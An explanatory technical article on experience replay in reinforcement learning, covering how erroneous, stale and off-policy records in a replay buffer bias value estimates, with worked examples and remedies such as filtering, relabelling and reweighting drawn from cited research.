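# Experience replay with erroneous or stale data: how replayed samples bias value estimates, and when to filter the buffer

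## What a replay buffer does and how its contents go wrong

Experience replay is a machine-learning technique in which a learner stores its past experience in a replay buffer and trains on it repeatedly. Each item in the buffer is called a record. The technique is used mainly in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Classifiers that learn from a stream of labelled examples also keep replay buffers, as do some training systems for language models, which reuse texts that an earlier version of the model produced.

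A faulty measurement does a little damage if the learner trains on it once, but more if a replay buffer supplies it repeatedly. A record can also become outdated after it is stored, because the environment or the learner's behavior has changed.

### States, actions and values

A wheeled robot carries bins from warehouse shelves to a packing table. At each step, its sensors measure its state s, which consists of its position, speed, battery level and distance to the nearest obstacles. The control program picks an action a, which is a pair of wheel speeds, and receives a reward r of 1 for a delivered bin, −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one trip, which ends with a delivery or a collision.

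The next reward alone is a poor guide to choosing an action, since almost every step gives a reward of 0. The program instead judges an action by the sum of all later rewards, with distant ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a delivery two steps from now adds 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 to the sum. The action value Q(s, a) is the average of that discounted sum if the robot takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. With good estimates of Q, the program can choose the best available action.

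Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the usual format of a record as (s, a, r, s′, d), where s′ is the next state and d is 1 if the episode ended there and 0 otherwise.

### One update, step by step

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the procedure as two alternating loops. The program acts for some number of steps and adds each record to the buffer; then it makes some number of updates from the buffer. In a single update the learner draws a batch of records at random and computes a target for each:

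y = r + γ (1 − d) Q(s′, a′)

It then moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards the target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [y − Q(s, a)]

The quantity in square brackets is the temporal-difference (TD) error. Suppose the robot drove forward, earned a reward of 0, and reached a state whose best action has an estimated value of 0.8. With γ = 0.9, the target is 0.72. If the old estimate was 0.50 and α is 0.1, the new estimate is 0.522. If the end flag had been 1, the second term would have been zero and so would the target.

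When a neural network produces the estimates, the learner adjusts the network's weights to shrink the average squared gap over the batch. The adjustment also shifts the estimates for similar states. Networks are used for this reason, but it also means that one bad record can affect the estimates for states it does not describe.

The learner chooses the next action a′ at training time rather than taking it from the record. Q-learning picks the action with the highest estimated value in s′, while other methods use the current policy to choose. This matters for records that an older policy collected.

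Only r in the target is measured. The rest is the learner's own estimate for a later state, and building a target from one's own estimates is called bootstrapping. It lets the learner update after every step without waiting for the end of a trip, but Murphy explains that the estimates can feed back into themselves and grow without limit. The danger is greatest when bootstrapping is combined with an approximate value function and data from a policy other than the one being evaluated, a combination textbooks call the deadly triad. Murphy illustrates this with a seven-state problem by Baird in which every reward is 0, so every true value is 0, and the approximation can represent those values exactly. The policy being evaluated always takes the same one of two actions, but the policy that generated the data took the other one six times in seven. The parameters diverge to infinity even though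 every record is correct.

Target networks are the common defence. The learner computes targets from a second copy of the value network, which it updates only occasionally or maintains as a slow moving average of the live network. This steadies the targets but doesn't correct them, because a wrong value that the live network has learned enters the targets with the next update.

In Q-learning, the value network also serves as the policy. This doesn't work for continuous wheel speeds, because the program cannot compare infinitely many actions at every step. Actor-critic methods therefore train two networks, a critic that estimates values and an actor that chooses actions. In the versions that rely most on replay, the actor learns to output the action that the critic rates highest, so stored rewards don't enter its update directly, but any error in the critic affects it. *Policy as Data* (2026)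 points out that both networks still use the buffer, since the critic fits its values to stored records and the actor computes its gradient from them. When Korniak, Czarnecki and colleagues (2026) shifted the draws towards newer records in *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?*, they attributed a 6.6 per cent gain in learning efficiency to the critic's batches and a 6.3 per cent gain to the actor's.

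### Why learners replay at all

*Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (Lin, 1992) introduced the idea and name of experience replay. Lin thought it wasteful to use an experience only once, since some experiences are rare and others, such as those that involve damage, are undesirable to repeat. He tested replay on a simulated creature that had to collect food and avoid four enemies on a 25-by-25 grid. Replay made the creature learn markedly faster in both the actor-critic and Q-learning versions, but made little difference to how well it played after 300 rounds.

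A second reason for replay is that consecutive records from one trip resemble each other, so a network that trains on them in sequence might see a hundred steps of one aisle, then a hundred of the next. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes how random draws break that correlation and average over many past behaviours, which damps oscillations. In *Finite-Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning with Experience Replay*, Lim and Lee (2023) proved that a larger buffer and a larger batch both help to control the error that correlated samples cause. Their proof covers only a table of values and a single fixed policy in an unchanging environment, so it leaves out the conditions under which a large buffer fills up with bad records.

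Replay became standard through the Deep Q-Network (DQN), which reached human-level scores on many Atari video games in 2015 (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*). DQN combined Q-learning with a neural network and kept the last million records in a buffer that worked as most still do. *Experience Replay with Random Reshuffling* (2025) describes the typical design as a fixed-size, first-in, first-out queue, where each new record overwrites the oldest once the queue is full. DQN drew stored records with equal probability, and Korniak and colleagues note that recent algorithms for continuous control often still do so by default.

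### How often a record comes back

*Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (Fedus et al., 2020) supplied the definitions that most later work uses. Capacity is the number of records the buffer holds. The age of a record is the number of gradient updates since the learner collected it. The replay ratio is the number of gradient updates per new environment step. In a full first-in, first-out buffer, the oldest record's age equals capacity times replay ratio. DQN made one update for every four steps, a ratio of 0.25, so the oldest record in its full buffer of a million was 250,000 updates old.

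A buffer's capacity does not by itself determine how old its records are. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a buffer of the newest 10,000 records with a "reservoir" of the same size that keeps a uniform sample of the whole history. The reservoir's records are on average far older.

Each DQN update drew 32 records. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015) calculate in *Prioritized Experience Replay* that the learner replays each record eight times on average. A record stays in a buffer of N records for N steps. During that time the learner makes N/4 updates, each of which picks the record with probability 32/N, so the expected number of replays is (N/4) × (32/N) = 8, whatever the buffer's capacity. Because the draws are random, the number of replays varies, but only about one record in 3,000 is never replayed.

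If the warehouse robot's bump sensor jams and spoils 1,000 records, the learner will therefore draw false records about 8,000 times. At DQN's settings, the last spoiled record stays in the buffer for another million steps, even after the sensor is repaired. The learner draws records from the start of training more than eight times each, because the buffer is still filling.

Other systems use ratios far above or below DQN's. Korniak and colleagues cite BRO, which makes ten updates per step, and FastTD3, which collects data from many simulators in parallel and makes one update per 64 steps. With ten updates per step and a batch of 32, each record would be replayed 320 times. *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* (2025) reports that ratios of four or more are now common among top-performing agents.

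The importance ratio measures how well a stored action matches the current policy, the one now in training. It is the action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy, which is the policy that chose the action. If the robot used to turn left at a certain corner half the time and now does so one time in twenty, a stored left turn there has a ratio of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. Calculating the ratio later requires storing the behaviour policy's probability along with the action. People often use a record's age instead, since an older policy has probably drifted further from the current one. Fedus and colleagues note that age is an unreliable proxy in some cases, such as when the learner cycles through a small set of policies.

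### Three kinds of fault

Lin remarked that a collection of past experiences amounts to a model of the environment, in which the frequency of each outcome implies its probability. The model can be wrong, out of date, or accurate about situations the learner no longer encounters.

An *erroneous record* was already false when the learner wrote it. For example, when the robot hits a shelf with the bump sensor jammed, the record shows a reward of 0 instead of −1. When the software interrupts a trip at the end of a shift, it sets the end flag to 1, as though the trip had ended naturally. A late camera frame puts the wrong next state into the record. A motor controller caps the wheel speed, so the logged action differs from what the wheels did.

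A surprising record can be accurate. In Lin's example, an action brings a heavy penalty 80 per cent of the time and nothing otherwise. A record of the action without a penalty is accurate, but a learner that replays it too often will come to rate the action as harmless. If the learner deletes the record as an outlier, it will rate the action too low.

A *stale record* was correct when it was stored but no longer is. Suppose the warehouse lays a smoother floor in half the building, and the same wheel speeds now carry the robot further. Every old record from that half shows a next state the robot would no longer reach, while records from the other half remain good. Lin warned in 1992 that if the laws of the environment change, past experiences "may become irrelevant or even harmful". The reward can also change while the physics stays the same. Suppose the manager sets a penalty of 0.5 for driving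 through the loading bay, where people walk, but thousands of stored trips through the bay show a penalty of 0. Only one field in those records is out of date, and it can be corrected from the new rule. Nobody knows the right next states for the new floor without driving there again.

Records from an earlier policy, usually called *off-policy data*, are also stale, but in a different sense. In its first week the robot crawled along the walls, so the records from that week are still accurate in every field, but a large share of them describe walls. Whether this does harm depends on what the learner estimates. Lin's actor-critic learner estimated the value of a state under the current policy, so replaying a bad action lowers the state's estimated value even if the policy now takes a good one. Q-learning keeps a separate value for each action, so replaying the bad action does no harm when the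 values are stored in a plain table, but it can when a network computes them, because the update changes weights that other values share.

Lin's remedy was to replay only actions that the current policy would choose with at least a minimum probability. A cut-off of 0.2 worked best for the actor-critic learner. For Q-learning, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 did about equally well, and replaying without a cut-off did badly. Many current critics estimate Q(s, a) and take a′ from the current policy, which makes them more like Lin's Q-learning case, so the 0.2 cut-off does not necessarily apply to them. They lose some of their protection against stale data when they store the sum of rewards over several steps, because an old policy chose the actions in between. Murphy notes that a target using this sum is strictly valid only if the current policy chose those actions.

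The method in *Policy as Data* learns from old-policy samples by design rather than treating them as a fault, because it defines its next actor by an average over past feedback. Even so, averaging over a long window pulls the result towards older policies, and a short window makes it noisier.

The same categories apply outside robotics. For a classifier, a record is an input with its label. A mislabelled photograph is erroneous, and a photograph is stale if someone has since redefined its category. For a language model, a record is a rollout, which consists of a prompt, the generated answer and its score. The grader may have marked a correct answer wrong, the marking scheme may have changed, or an older version of the model may have generated the answer.

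### Four things to do about it

*Blocking* keeps a record out of the buffer when the robot collects it, for example whenever the bump sensor fails a self-test, so it can only work on faults that exist at that moment. *Filtering* deletes stored records or skips them when the learner computes an update.

*Relabelling* keeps the record but recomputes its reward, label or target. Robot learning has long used relabelling for another purpose. In hindsight relabelling, which Murphy describes, the learner takes a trip that missed its goal, treats the place where the trip ended as the goal, and recomputes the rewards to match. Relabelling can repair a record only if someone can compute the right value from what the record still contains.

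*Reweighting* keeps the record but changes how often the learner draws it or how much its gradient counts. Korniak and colleagues use it to favour new records. Schaul and colleagues favour records with a large TD error, then multiply each update by a weight that offsets the uneven draws. This weight is different from the importance ratio between two policies, although both are described as importance sampling. A false reward tends to produce a large TD error, so their scheme tends to draw erroneous records more often. They caution that TD error can be a poor guide when rewards are noisy.

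The table shows which remedies could apply to which fault, leaving aside how well they work.

| Fault | Field affected | Blocking | Filtering | Relabelling | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False reward | r | yes | yes | if another log holds the truth | yes |
| False end flag | d | yes | yes | yes, from the trip log | yes |
| False sensor reading or logged action | s, a or s′ | yes | yes | only from raw sensor data | yes |
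| Changed environment | s′, sometimes r and d | no | yes | only with a model of the new environment | yes |
| Changed reward function | r | no | yes | yes, with the new function | yes |
| Earlier policy | none; the mix of states and actions is off | no | yes | multi-step targets only | yes, by importance ratio |

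## How a wrong record distorts the value function

A learner that replays a false record settles on an estimate equal to the average of the targets it draws, so repeated replay does not keep increasing the error. The size of the error depends on what share of the draws is false and how wrong the false targets are. A problem with only one state is enough to calculate this error.

### One state that loops to itself

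Suppose every step leads back to the same state and earns a reward of 1, with γ = 0.9. The value V equals the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, which is the same state again:

V = 1 + 0.9V, so V = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10

If 10 per cent of the records show a reward of −1, the average reward in the buffer is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. The learner's value estimate then converges to 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8.

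Suppose instead that every reward is right but 10 per cent of the records have a false end flag. The target for those records is the reward alone, so the learner adds the value of the next state in only nine updates out of ten:

V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9V, so V = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.3

A false terminal flag does more damage than a false reward. The false reward lowers a target by 2, whereas the false flag removes the whole discounted future, which is worth 9 when the estimate is right. The two errors also grow differently with γ. If a share p of the rewards is wrong by an amount e, the value is off by pe/(1 − γ). False flags in a share p of the records have the same effect as reducing the discount factor to γ(1 − p), so the learner gives less weight to future rewards. At γ = 0.99, the true value is 100. False rewards in a tenth of the records lower it to 80, while false flags in a tenth lower it to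 about 9. False flags in just one record in a hundred would halve it.

A false terminal flag isn't always worse than a reward error. It does no harm if the next state's value is 0, and a large enough reward error can do more harm. False flags can also raise the value estimate. If the reward per step is −1 instead of +1, they leave out future negative rewards, and the estimate converges to −5.3 when the true value is −10.

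Extra replay gets a table-based learner to the wrong value sooner, but only a change in which records it draws alters that value. If the learner in this example used the prioritised replay of Schaul and colleagues, which draws records in proportion to their TD error, without the correcting weights, the false rewards would make up a quarter of its draws and the value would settle at 5 instead of 8.

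### Time limits recorded as endings

Simulators usually reset a robot after a fixed number of steps, and the software often stores the reset as a true ending. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) calls this a common mistake. The paper proposes using the reward alone as the target only when the environment ended the episode, and still bootstrapping from the last state when the time limit ended it.

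The self-loop formula gives a rough estimate of how far values fall if the resets are spread evenly across states. At γ = 0.99, a limit of 1,000 steps lowers values by about 9 per cent, a limit of 300 by 25 per cent and a limit of 50 by 66 per cent.

Pardo and colleagues show that treating timeouts as endings can change the policy. Their gridworld had a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite one, each move gave a reward of -1, and episodes lasted at most three steps. In cells away from the goals, a learner that treated timeouts as endings left the next state's value out of a third of its updates. A cell beside the large reward had a value of 49. By their formula, the next cell out had a value of 31.3 instead of 47.5, and the one beyond that 19.7 instead of 46.0. The learner therefore valued a cell three moves from the large reward only slightly more than a cell beside the small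 one, which had a value of 19. It always headed for the nearest goal, but when it bootstrapped at timeouts, it always went for the larger reward.

In another experiment, Pardo and colleagues reproduced Zhang and Sutton's finding that a large replay buffer could badly hurt Q-learning. They trained a tabular Q-learner on a gridworld with a reward of −1 per step and a limit of 200 steps. Over 30 random seeds, performance fell quickly as the buffer grew if the learner treated timeouts as terminal, but buffer size made almost no difference if it bootstrapped at them. Most of the harm therefore came from the wrong terminal flag rather than the age of the data. Larger buffers probably did more harm because an early policy times out often, and a large buffer keeps those false endings long after the policy has improved.

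The correction also helped on larger tasks, although the learner there was PPO, which trains on fresh data and keeps no replay buffer. A simulated one-legged robot trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. *Learning to Locomote*, a study of environment design for simulated walking robots, also found significant gains from bootstrapping at time limits, especially for the two robots that reached the limit most readily.

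The terminal flag is correct if the real task lasts exactly 300 steps, because the future after step 300 is then worth nothing. The problem in that case is that the state doesn't show how much time is left, and Pardo and colleagues recommend adding the remaining time to it.

### Reward errors that average out and those that don't

If a noisy sensor adds 2 to the reward half the time and subtracts 2 the other half, the average reward in the loop is still 1 and the value is still 10. Such zero-mean noise mostly adds variance. Collecting more data averages it out, but replaying the same data more often does not, because each record has the same error every time it is drawn. With 25 records and noise of standard deviation 1, the average reward is typically off by 0.2 and the loop's value by 2.

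Collecting more data does not remove a systematic error. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, studied rewards that flip to another value at a fixed rate. In one test they used CartPole, a game in which the learner balances a pole on a cart and earns 1 per step for up to 200 steps, and flipped some of those rewards to −1. DQN's average score was 187 at a noise rate of 0.1 and 173 at 0.3, but only 17 at 0.7.

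At a flip rate of e, the average reward per step is 1 − 2e, which may explain why the score held up and then collapsed. When e is below one half, the average is positive, so the values shrink but a long episode is still worth more than a short one. A value function can therefore be badly biased and still rank the actions correctly. At a flip rate of 0.7, the average is −0.4, and the learner does best by dropping the pole. Errors that affect some actions more than others can change the ranking at much lower rates, for example when the warehouse robot's bump sensor fails in only one aisle. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the flip model to continuous rewards and includes errors that change which policy is best.

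Wang and colleagues propose a form of relabelling that requires knowing the error rates but not which records are false. If a true 1 is recorded as −1 a tenth of the time, the learner replaces every stored 1 with 1.1/0.9 ≈ 1.22 and leaves every −1 alone. The average is then 0.9 × 1.22 − 0.1 = 1, which restores the loop's value to 10. The method increases variance, and for two reward levels it breaks down as the sum of the two flip rates approaches 1.

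When the noise rates are unknown, the learner can estimate them by majority vote over the rewards it observes on repeated visits to the same state and action, provided the true reward there is fixed. With estimated rates, DQN scored 187 on CartPole at a noise rate of 0.3 and 189 at 0.7. At a rate of 0.3, the corrected rewards raised PPO's average score across five Atari games by 81 per cent, but its score on Seaquest fell from 409 to 262. Each setting usually had three training runs, so the result for any one game is uncertain.

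Wang and colleagues also tried averaging the noisy rewards without correcting their bias. On CartPole this generally failed to produce the best policy, as one would expect when the average is biased.

### How the error spreads

An error in one state's value enters the target of every state that leads to it, shrinking by a factor of γ with each step back. An error of 5 is still 1.7 ten steps earlier at γ = 0.9, and 1.8 a hundred steps earlier at γ = 0.99. In a loop, the error returns to the state where it started, so at γ = 0.9 an average reward error of 0.2 per step becomes an error of 2 in the value.

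A neural network also spreads the error to similar states. *DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) illustrates this with a tree of seven states. Episodes start at the root and earn a reward at a leaf, and the approximation cannot fully separate some states from others. The learner visits each leaf less often than the states above it, so leaf values stay wrong while it uses them to update those states. These updates then corrupt correct values elsewhere. If the learner instead updates from the leaves towards the root, it converges in a few rounds.

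Correct records can produce the same drift if too many of their neighbours are missing. Panahi, Ashrafi and Du (2026), in *Endpoint Replay*, tested this in PinBall, a simulated ball-steering task. They collected sets of 1,000 correct records from a trained policy and first trained the learners on a full set. One learner then continued training on about 100 isolated records. Its targets used the values of next states from which no remaining record started, so no update corrected those values directly, and the estimates diverged. Another learner continued on the same number of records, but each covered up to ten steps and started where the previous one ended, and its estimates were accurate.

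Filtering out a false record removes a wrong target, but it may also remove the only update for a state that other records bootstrap from. Repairing the record, if possible, avoids that problem.

The maximum in the Q-learning update passes some errors back to earlier states and reduces or removes others. Suppose two actions are worth 8 and 7. If the estimate for the better action is 3 too low, the maximum drops only from 8 to 7, the value of the other action. If the estimate for the worse action is 3 too high, the maximum rises from 8 to 10. If the estimate for the worse action is too low, the maximum stays at 8 and the error doesn't affect the values of earlier states.

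Zero-mean noise in value estimates can become bias when an update takes the maximum over actions. Suppose two actions are both worth 8, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. At least one estimate is too high in three cases out of four, so the maximum averages 8.5 even though each estimate is right on average. The bias grows with the noise and with the number of actions of similar value. It disappears if one action is so much better that noise never changes which action has the highest estimate. An actor-critic can have the same bias because its actor is also trained to favor actions with high estimates.

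Double DQN, which Panahi and colleagues describe as the usual improvement, picks an action with the live network and estimates that action's value with the target network. This works best when the two networks have different errors. Both have learned from the same buffer, so a false reward stored there can distort both networks' value estimates.

### When new experience corrects the error

An online learner tries the actions it overrates. If the bump sensor missed several collisions in a narrow aisle, the robot will drive there again and, once repaired, the sensor will record the collisions. But if the sensor gave false alarms in a clear aisle, the robot will avoid that aisle and collect no evidence that it is safe unless it explores. When the false alarms leave the buffer, the learner may have no records of the aisle, and its estimate will depend on records of similar places.

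Kumar and colleagues call the correction of overrated actions "corrective feedback". It works well in a bandit problem, where each choice earns an immediate reward and has no later consequences. The learner picks an action because its estimated value is too high, receives the true reward and lowers the estimate.

New experience can correct a wrong value in a replay buffer only after the fault has stopped, since a sensor that still misses collisions will add records that support the wrong value. Old records also slow the correction. Suppose 100 records give an action a reward of 1 when the true reward is 0. After 100 more trials with correctly recorded rewards, half the records are still false and the average reward is 0.5.

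Bootstrapping causes a further failure, which Kumar and colleagues studied. If the next state's value is wrong, revisiting the current state only copies the error again. They gave a Q-learner every possible record from a 16-by-16 gridworld to rule out missing data as the cause. For long periods, the error grew most in the states the policy visited most. In a bandit, more visits were associated with falling error until the learner converged. Sampling from a replay buffer led to poor final values less often than using only the latest policy's data, but the error still rose sharply at times. They also proved that in some environments the number of rounds needed grows exponentially with the length of the task, even with near-perfect features and every record available.

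Their method, DisCor, reweights the buffer. A second network estimates Δ, the error accumulated in each action value, and each record gets a weight proportional to

exp(−γΔ(s′, a′)/τ)

where τ controls how strongly the weights differ. Records whose targets rest on doubtful values therefore count for less. On a benchmark of ten robot tasks learned together, DisCor had a success rate 50 per cent higher than that of soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard actor-critic method. When Kumar and colleagues added zero-mean noise to the rewards of simulated robots, it learned slightly faster than SAC and performed better.

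DisCor weights each record according to the error its target inherits from the next state, not according to whether the stored fields are true. The target of a record with a false end flag inherits no error, so the formula would give that record the highest weight. Reweighting also can't supply the experience needed to correct an undervalued action, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the method can use only the records the policy has collected.

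### Comparing the fields of a record

In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) corrupted one field at a time in 30 per cent of the records. They used "medium-replay" datasets, which are the saved replay buffers of SAC agents in training, for three simulated robots. The learners trained only on this fixed data. Yang and colleagues then tested them in the undamaged environment, with four random seeds.

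The table shows scores averaged over the three robots, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. EDAC trains many critics and lowers its value estimates for actions on which they disagree. IQL (implicit Q-learning) trains its actor to imitate stored actions, with more weight on the better ones. Yang and colleagues propose RIQL, a more robust version of IQL.

| Damaged field | EDAC | IQL | RIQL |
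|---|---|---|---|
| State | 1 | 34 | 39 |
| Action | 77 | 63 | 73 |
| Reward | 15 | 59 | 71 |
| Next state | 1 | 19 | 58 |

The errors were not comparable in size across fields, which makes the result for next states more striking. Yang and colleagues shifted each next-state measurement by at most one standard deviation, but replaced rewards with random numbers between −30 and 30 because smaller reward errors did little harm. Those numbers average zero, so they shrink the average reward by 30 per cent without favouring particular actions. In a separate test they reversed the sign of 30 per cent of the rewards, and IQL still averaged 58. This fits the CartPole results, where flip rates below one half left the ranking intact.

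When a record contains a false next state, the learner computes its target from the value of the wrong state. The altered measurements may describe a position the robot never reaches, where no record corrects the network's estimate. Yang and colleagues found that corrupted next states occasionally produced extreme targets, while corrupted rewards barely changed the spread of the targets.

RIQL makes three changes to IQL. It puts the state measurements on a common scale, trains several critics and uses a low quantile of their estimates, and replaces squared error with the Huber loss. This loss is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, which limits the influence of any one target. When Yang and colleagues removed the changes one at a time, they found that the Huber loss contributed most.

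In the loop, Huber loss reduces the bias from wrong records. With a threshold of 1, the learner settles at about 8.9 whether a tenth of the rewards are −1 or a tenth of the flags are false, compared with 8 and 5.3 respectively under squared error. But Huber loss also plays down rare events that are recorded correctly, such as a heavily penalized collision that an action causes one time in ten.

RIQL uses a low quantile instead of training two critics and taking the lower estimate, a common safeguard against overestimation. When next states were damaged, that safeguard repeatedly lowered IQL's values until they became hugely negative. RIQL's settings differed by robot and by damaged field, so someone who doesn't know which field is faulty may see a smaller benefit.

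Online learning should also be vulnerable to damaged next states, because online critics build their targets in the same way. IQL's scores probably overstate how well a typical online actor-critic would do, because online actors usually follow the critic's gradient. When Yang and colleagues had the actor do this instead of imitating stored actions, performance under mixed damage fell almost to zero. On the other hand, an online learner can test an overrated action, which is impossible with a fixed dataset.

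*Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct test. The robots trained on damaged datasets of the same kind and then collected new data in an undamaged environment, but half of the new trajectories were corrupted on their way into the buffer. Over five seeds, IQL's average rose from 58 to 77 with damaged rewards and from 67 to 83 with damaged actions. It fell from 18 to 15 with damaged next states and from 35 to 25 with damaged states. New experience thus made up for damaged rewards and actions but not for damaged states or next states, even though much of the new data was sound. More updates per new trajectory helped with damaged actions but slightly lowered performance overall.

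## How records from earlier policies distort an actor-critic

Even accurate records can lead the learner to wrong value estimates if an earlier policy collected them. The error comes from which records the buffer holds and how many of each, so checking them one at a time won't reveal it.

### When old records do no harm

Suppose the warehouse robot used to turn left at a junction nine times in ten and now turns right nine times in ten. The critic is a table with a separate entry for each state and action, and the buffer holds plenty of records of both turns. The stored reward and next state record what followed a left turn, whichever policy chose it, and the learner takes the next action a′ from the current policy. The average target for a left turn is therefore the same whether left turns make up 90 per cent of the junction's records or 10 per cent. The old policy affects only how often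 the learner updates each entry, and therefore how quickly the entry settles. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) gives this as the reason SAC can use records from any policy. The argument does not apply to targets that sum rewards over several steps.

In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) proved that Q-learning with a table and a fixed buffer converges to the optimal values of an imaginary environment, in which the probability of each outcome of an action equals its frequency in the buffer. One record of each action in each state is enough to learn the correct values if the real environment is deterministic, but the learner needs many if outcomes are random. For example, if an action succeeds half the time and the old policy tried it only twice, there is a one in four chance that both tries succeeded,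 in which case the learner will treat success as certain. An action with no records keeps its initial value.

Data from old policies is harmless if the critic uses one-step targets, stores its values in a table, and has enough records of every action. Actor-critics for robots use neural networks instead of tables, and their actions are continuous, so the buffer can never cover every action.

### A critic fits the states it sees most

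A network with limited capacity can't match every value exactly, so it fits best where the buffer has most data. Take two states, A with a true value of 0 and B with a true value of 10, and a critic with a single parameter v that serves as the estimate for both. If a share p of the draws comes from B, the average squared error is

(1 − p)(v − 0)² + p(v − 10)²

which is smallest at v = 10p. Suppose the old policy spent 80 per cent of its time in A, while the current one spends 80 per cent in B. Training on the old records gives v = 2, and training on the current policy's own records would give v = 8. Over the states that the current policy visits, the mean squared error is 52 with the first fit and 16 with the second.

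The difference can change what the robot does. Suppose it can take a sure 5 instead of entering B, which is worth 10. The robot will take the 5 if the critic has v = 2. With v = 8 it will correctly enter B, but it will also choose A over a sure 5 when it should take the 5, though the current policy seldom visits A.

The importance ratio doesn't correct this error, because it adjusts the mix of actions within a state but not the mix of states. The learner would also need to weight each record by its state's frequency under the current policy divided by that state's frequency in the buffer: 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for A and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for B. These weights return v to 8. But nobody stores these visit frequencies, so the learner has to estimate them. Fujimoto and colleagues add that reweighting cannot help if the buffer lacks the states and actions that the current policy favours.

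A second parameter would remove the conflict in this example, and larger networks should reduce it in general. Drawing newer records more often also helps, but it makes the critic less accurate in the long run. *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2025) splits the critic's error under replay into the error that would remain after unlimited updates and the additional error from stopping sooner. Uniform draws minimize the remaining error for a given buffer. Draws concentrated on the current policy's states leave a larger remaining error, but the critic can approach it in fewer updates. Since an actor-critic changes its policy after every few critic updates, the faster option may be better.

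### Actions the buffer does not contain

Old policies drove the robot down a corridor at 0.2 and 0.4 metres per second, and those speeds are worth 2 and 4. A critic that extrapolates linearly from these values will predict a value of 10 at 1 metre per second. The robot would hit the end wall at that speed and earn −1, but no record contains such a crash. The actor learns to output the action with the highest estimate, so it moves towards 1 metre per second. Every record that leads into the corridor then gets a target of 0.9 × 10 = 9, when the best recorded speed would give 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. The error comes from the next action, a′, which the learner supplied itself, even though all the stored fields are correct.

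Fujimoto and colleagues call this extrapolation error. They use the term for any value error caused by a mismatch between the states and actions in the buffer and those of the current policy, so it also covers the two-state example and the action with only two tries. The estimate for an untried action can be too low or too high, but training shifts the actor toward actions with high estimates.

They tested how much harm this does on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using DDPG, an actor-critic with one critic and an actor that outputs a single action for each state. In one experiment they trained a DDPG agent for a million steps while adding heavy random noise to its actions to vary the records, and kept all of them. They then trained a new DDPG agent on this buffer without letting it act. Its value estimates were highly unstable, and it performed much worse than the agent that had collected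 the data. In another experiment the buffer held a million records from an expert agent. The new agent soon began to choose actions the expert had not taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn.

In the most informative experiment, two DDPG agents trained side by side for a million steps. Both learned from the same growing buffer, but only one acted in the environment. The other did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the acting agent's stayed stable.

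The two agents had identical records, so the quality of the data cannot explain the gap. Fujimoto and colleagues attribute it to the agents' different starting policies. The acting agent tried the actions it overrated and stored the results, but the buffer got a record of an action the watching agent overrated only if the acting agent happened to do something similar.

An ordinary online learner collects its own data, like the acting agent, so DDPG usually works even with a replay buffer full of old records. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that such off-policy algorithms normally explore close to their current policy, so much of the buffer resembles what that policy would do. A learner is more like the watching agent if most of its records come from human demonstrations, other robots or a much older version of itself.

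Results from their proposed method, BCQ, support this diagnosis. BCQ restricts the policy to actions that resemble those recorded in similar states. It matched or beat the policy that collected the data on every task they tried, and its value estimates were stable. With slightly different settings, it sometimes became unstable when it learned alongside an acting agent on another simulated robot.

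The problem also occurs when there are only a few actions. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) trained several methods on Atari records from a single policy. The existing methods did worse than both that policy and a DQN that collected its own data. The methods that scored best also had stable value estimates.

### The deadly triad

Extrapolation can introduce a wrong value into a target. The error can then grow without limit when bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy data are combined (the "deadly triad"), even if every action is in the buffer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a two-state, one-parameter problem by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy.

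State C leads to state D. Each step from D has a small chance of ending the episode and otherwise leads back to D. Every reward is 0, so both true values are 0. The critic estimates C's value as w and D's as 2w, so both estimates are correct when w = 0. Suppose w is 1, γ is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.1. The target for C is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so an update at C raises w by 0.1 × (1.8 − 1) = 0.08. This also raises D's estimate, which raises the next target for C. Each update at C multiplies w by 1.08, so after a hundred of them w is about 2,200.

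Each update at D lowers w. If we ignore the small chance that the episode ends, the target for D is also 1.8, against an estimate of 2. D's estimate changes by 2 for every change of 1 in w, so the update lowers w by 0.04. The learner therefore needs about two updates at D for each one at C to keep w from growing. A policy that stays in D for ten steps per visit provides far more than that in its own data, but a buffer with equal numbers of C and D records provides too few, so w diverges even though every record is correct. If the learner stored each state's value separately in a table, an update at C would not change D's value and the growth could not start.

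When van Hasselt and colleagues gave the critic an extra learned parameter, u, and estimated each value as w(1 + u) or w(2 + u), the estimates grew at first, as before, but then fell and converged to 0.

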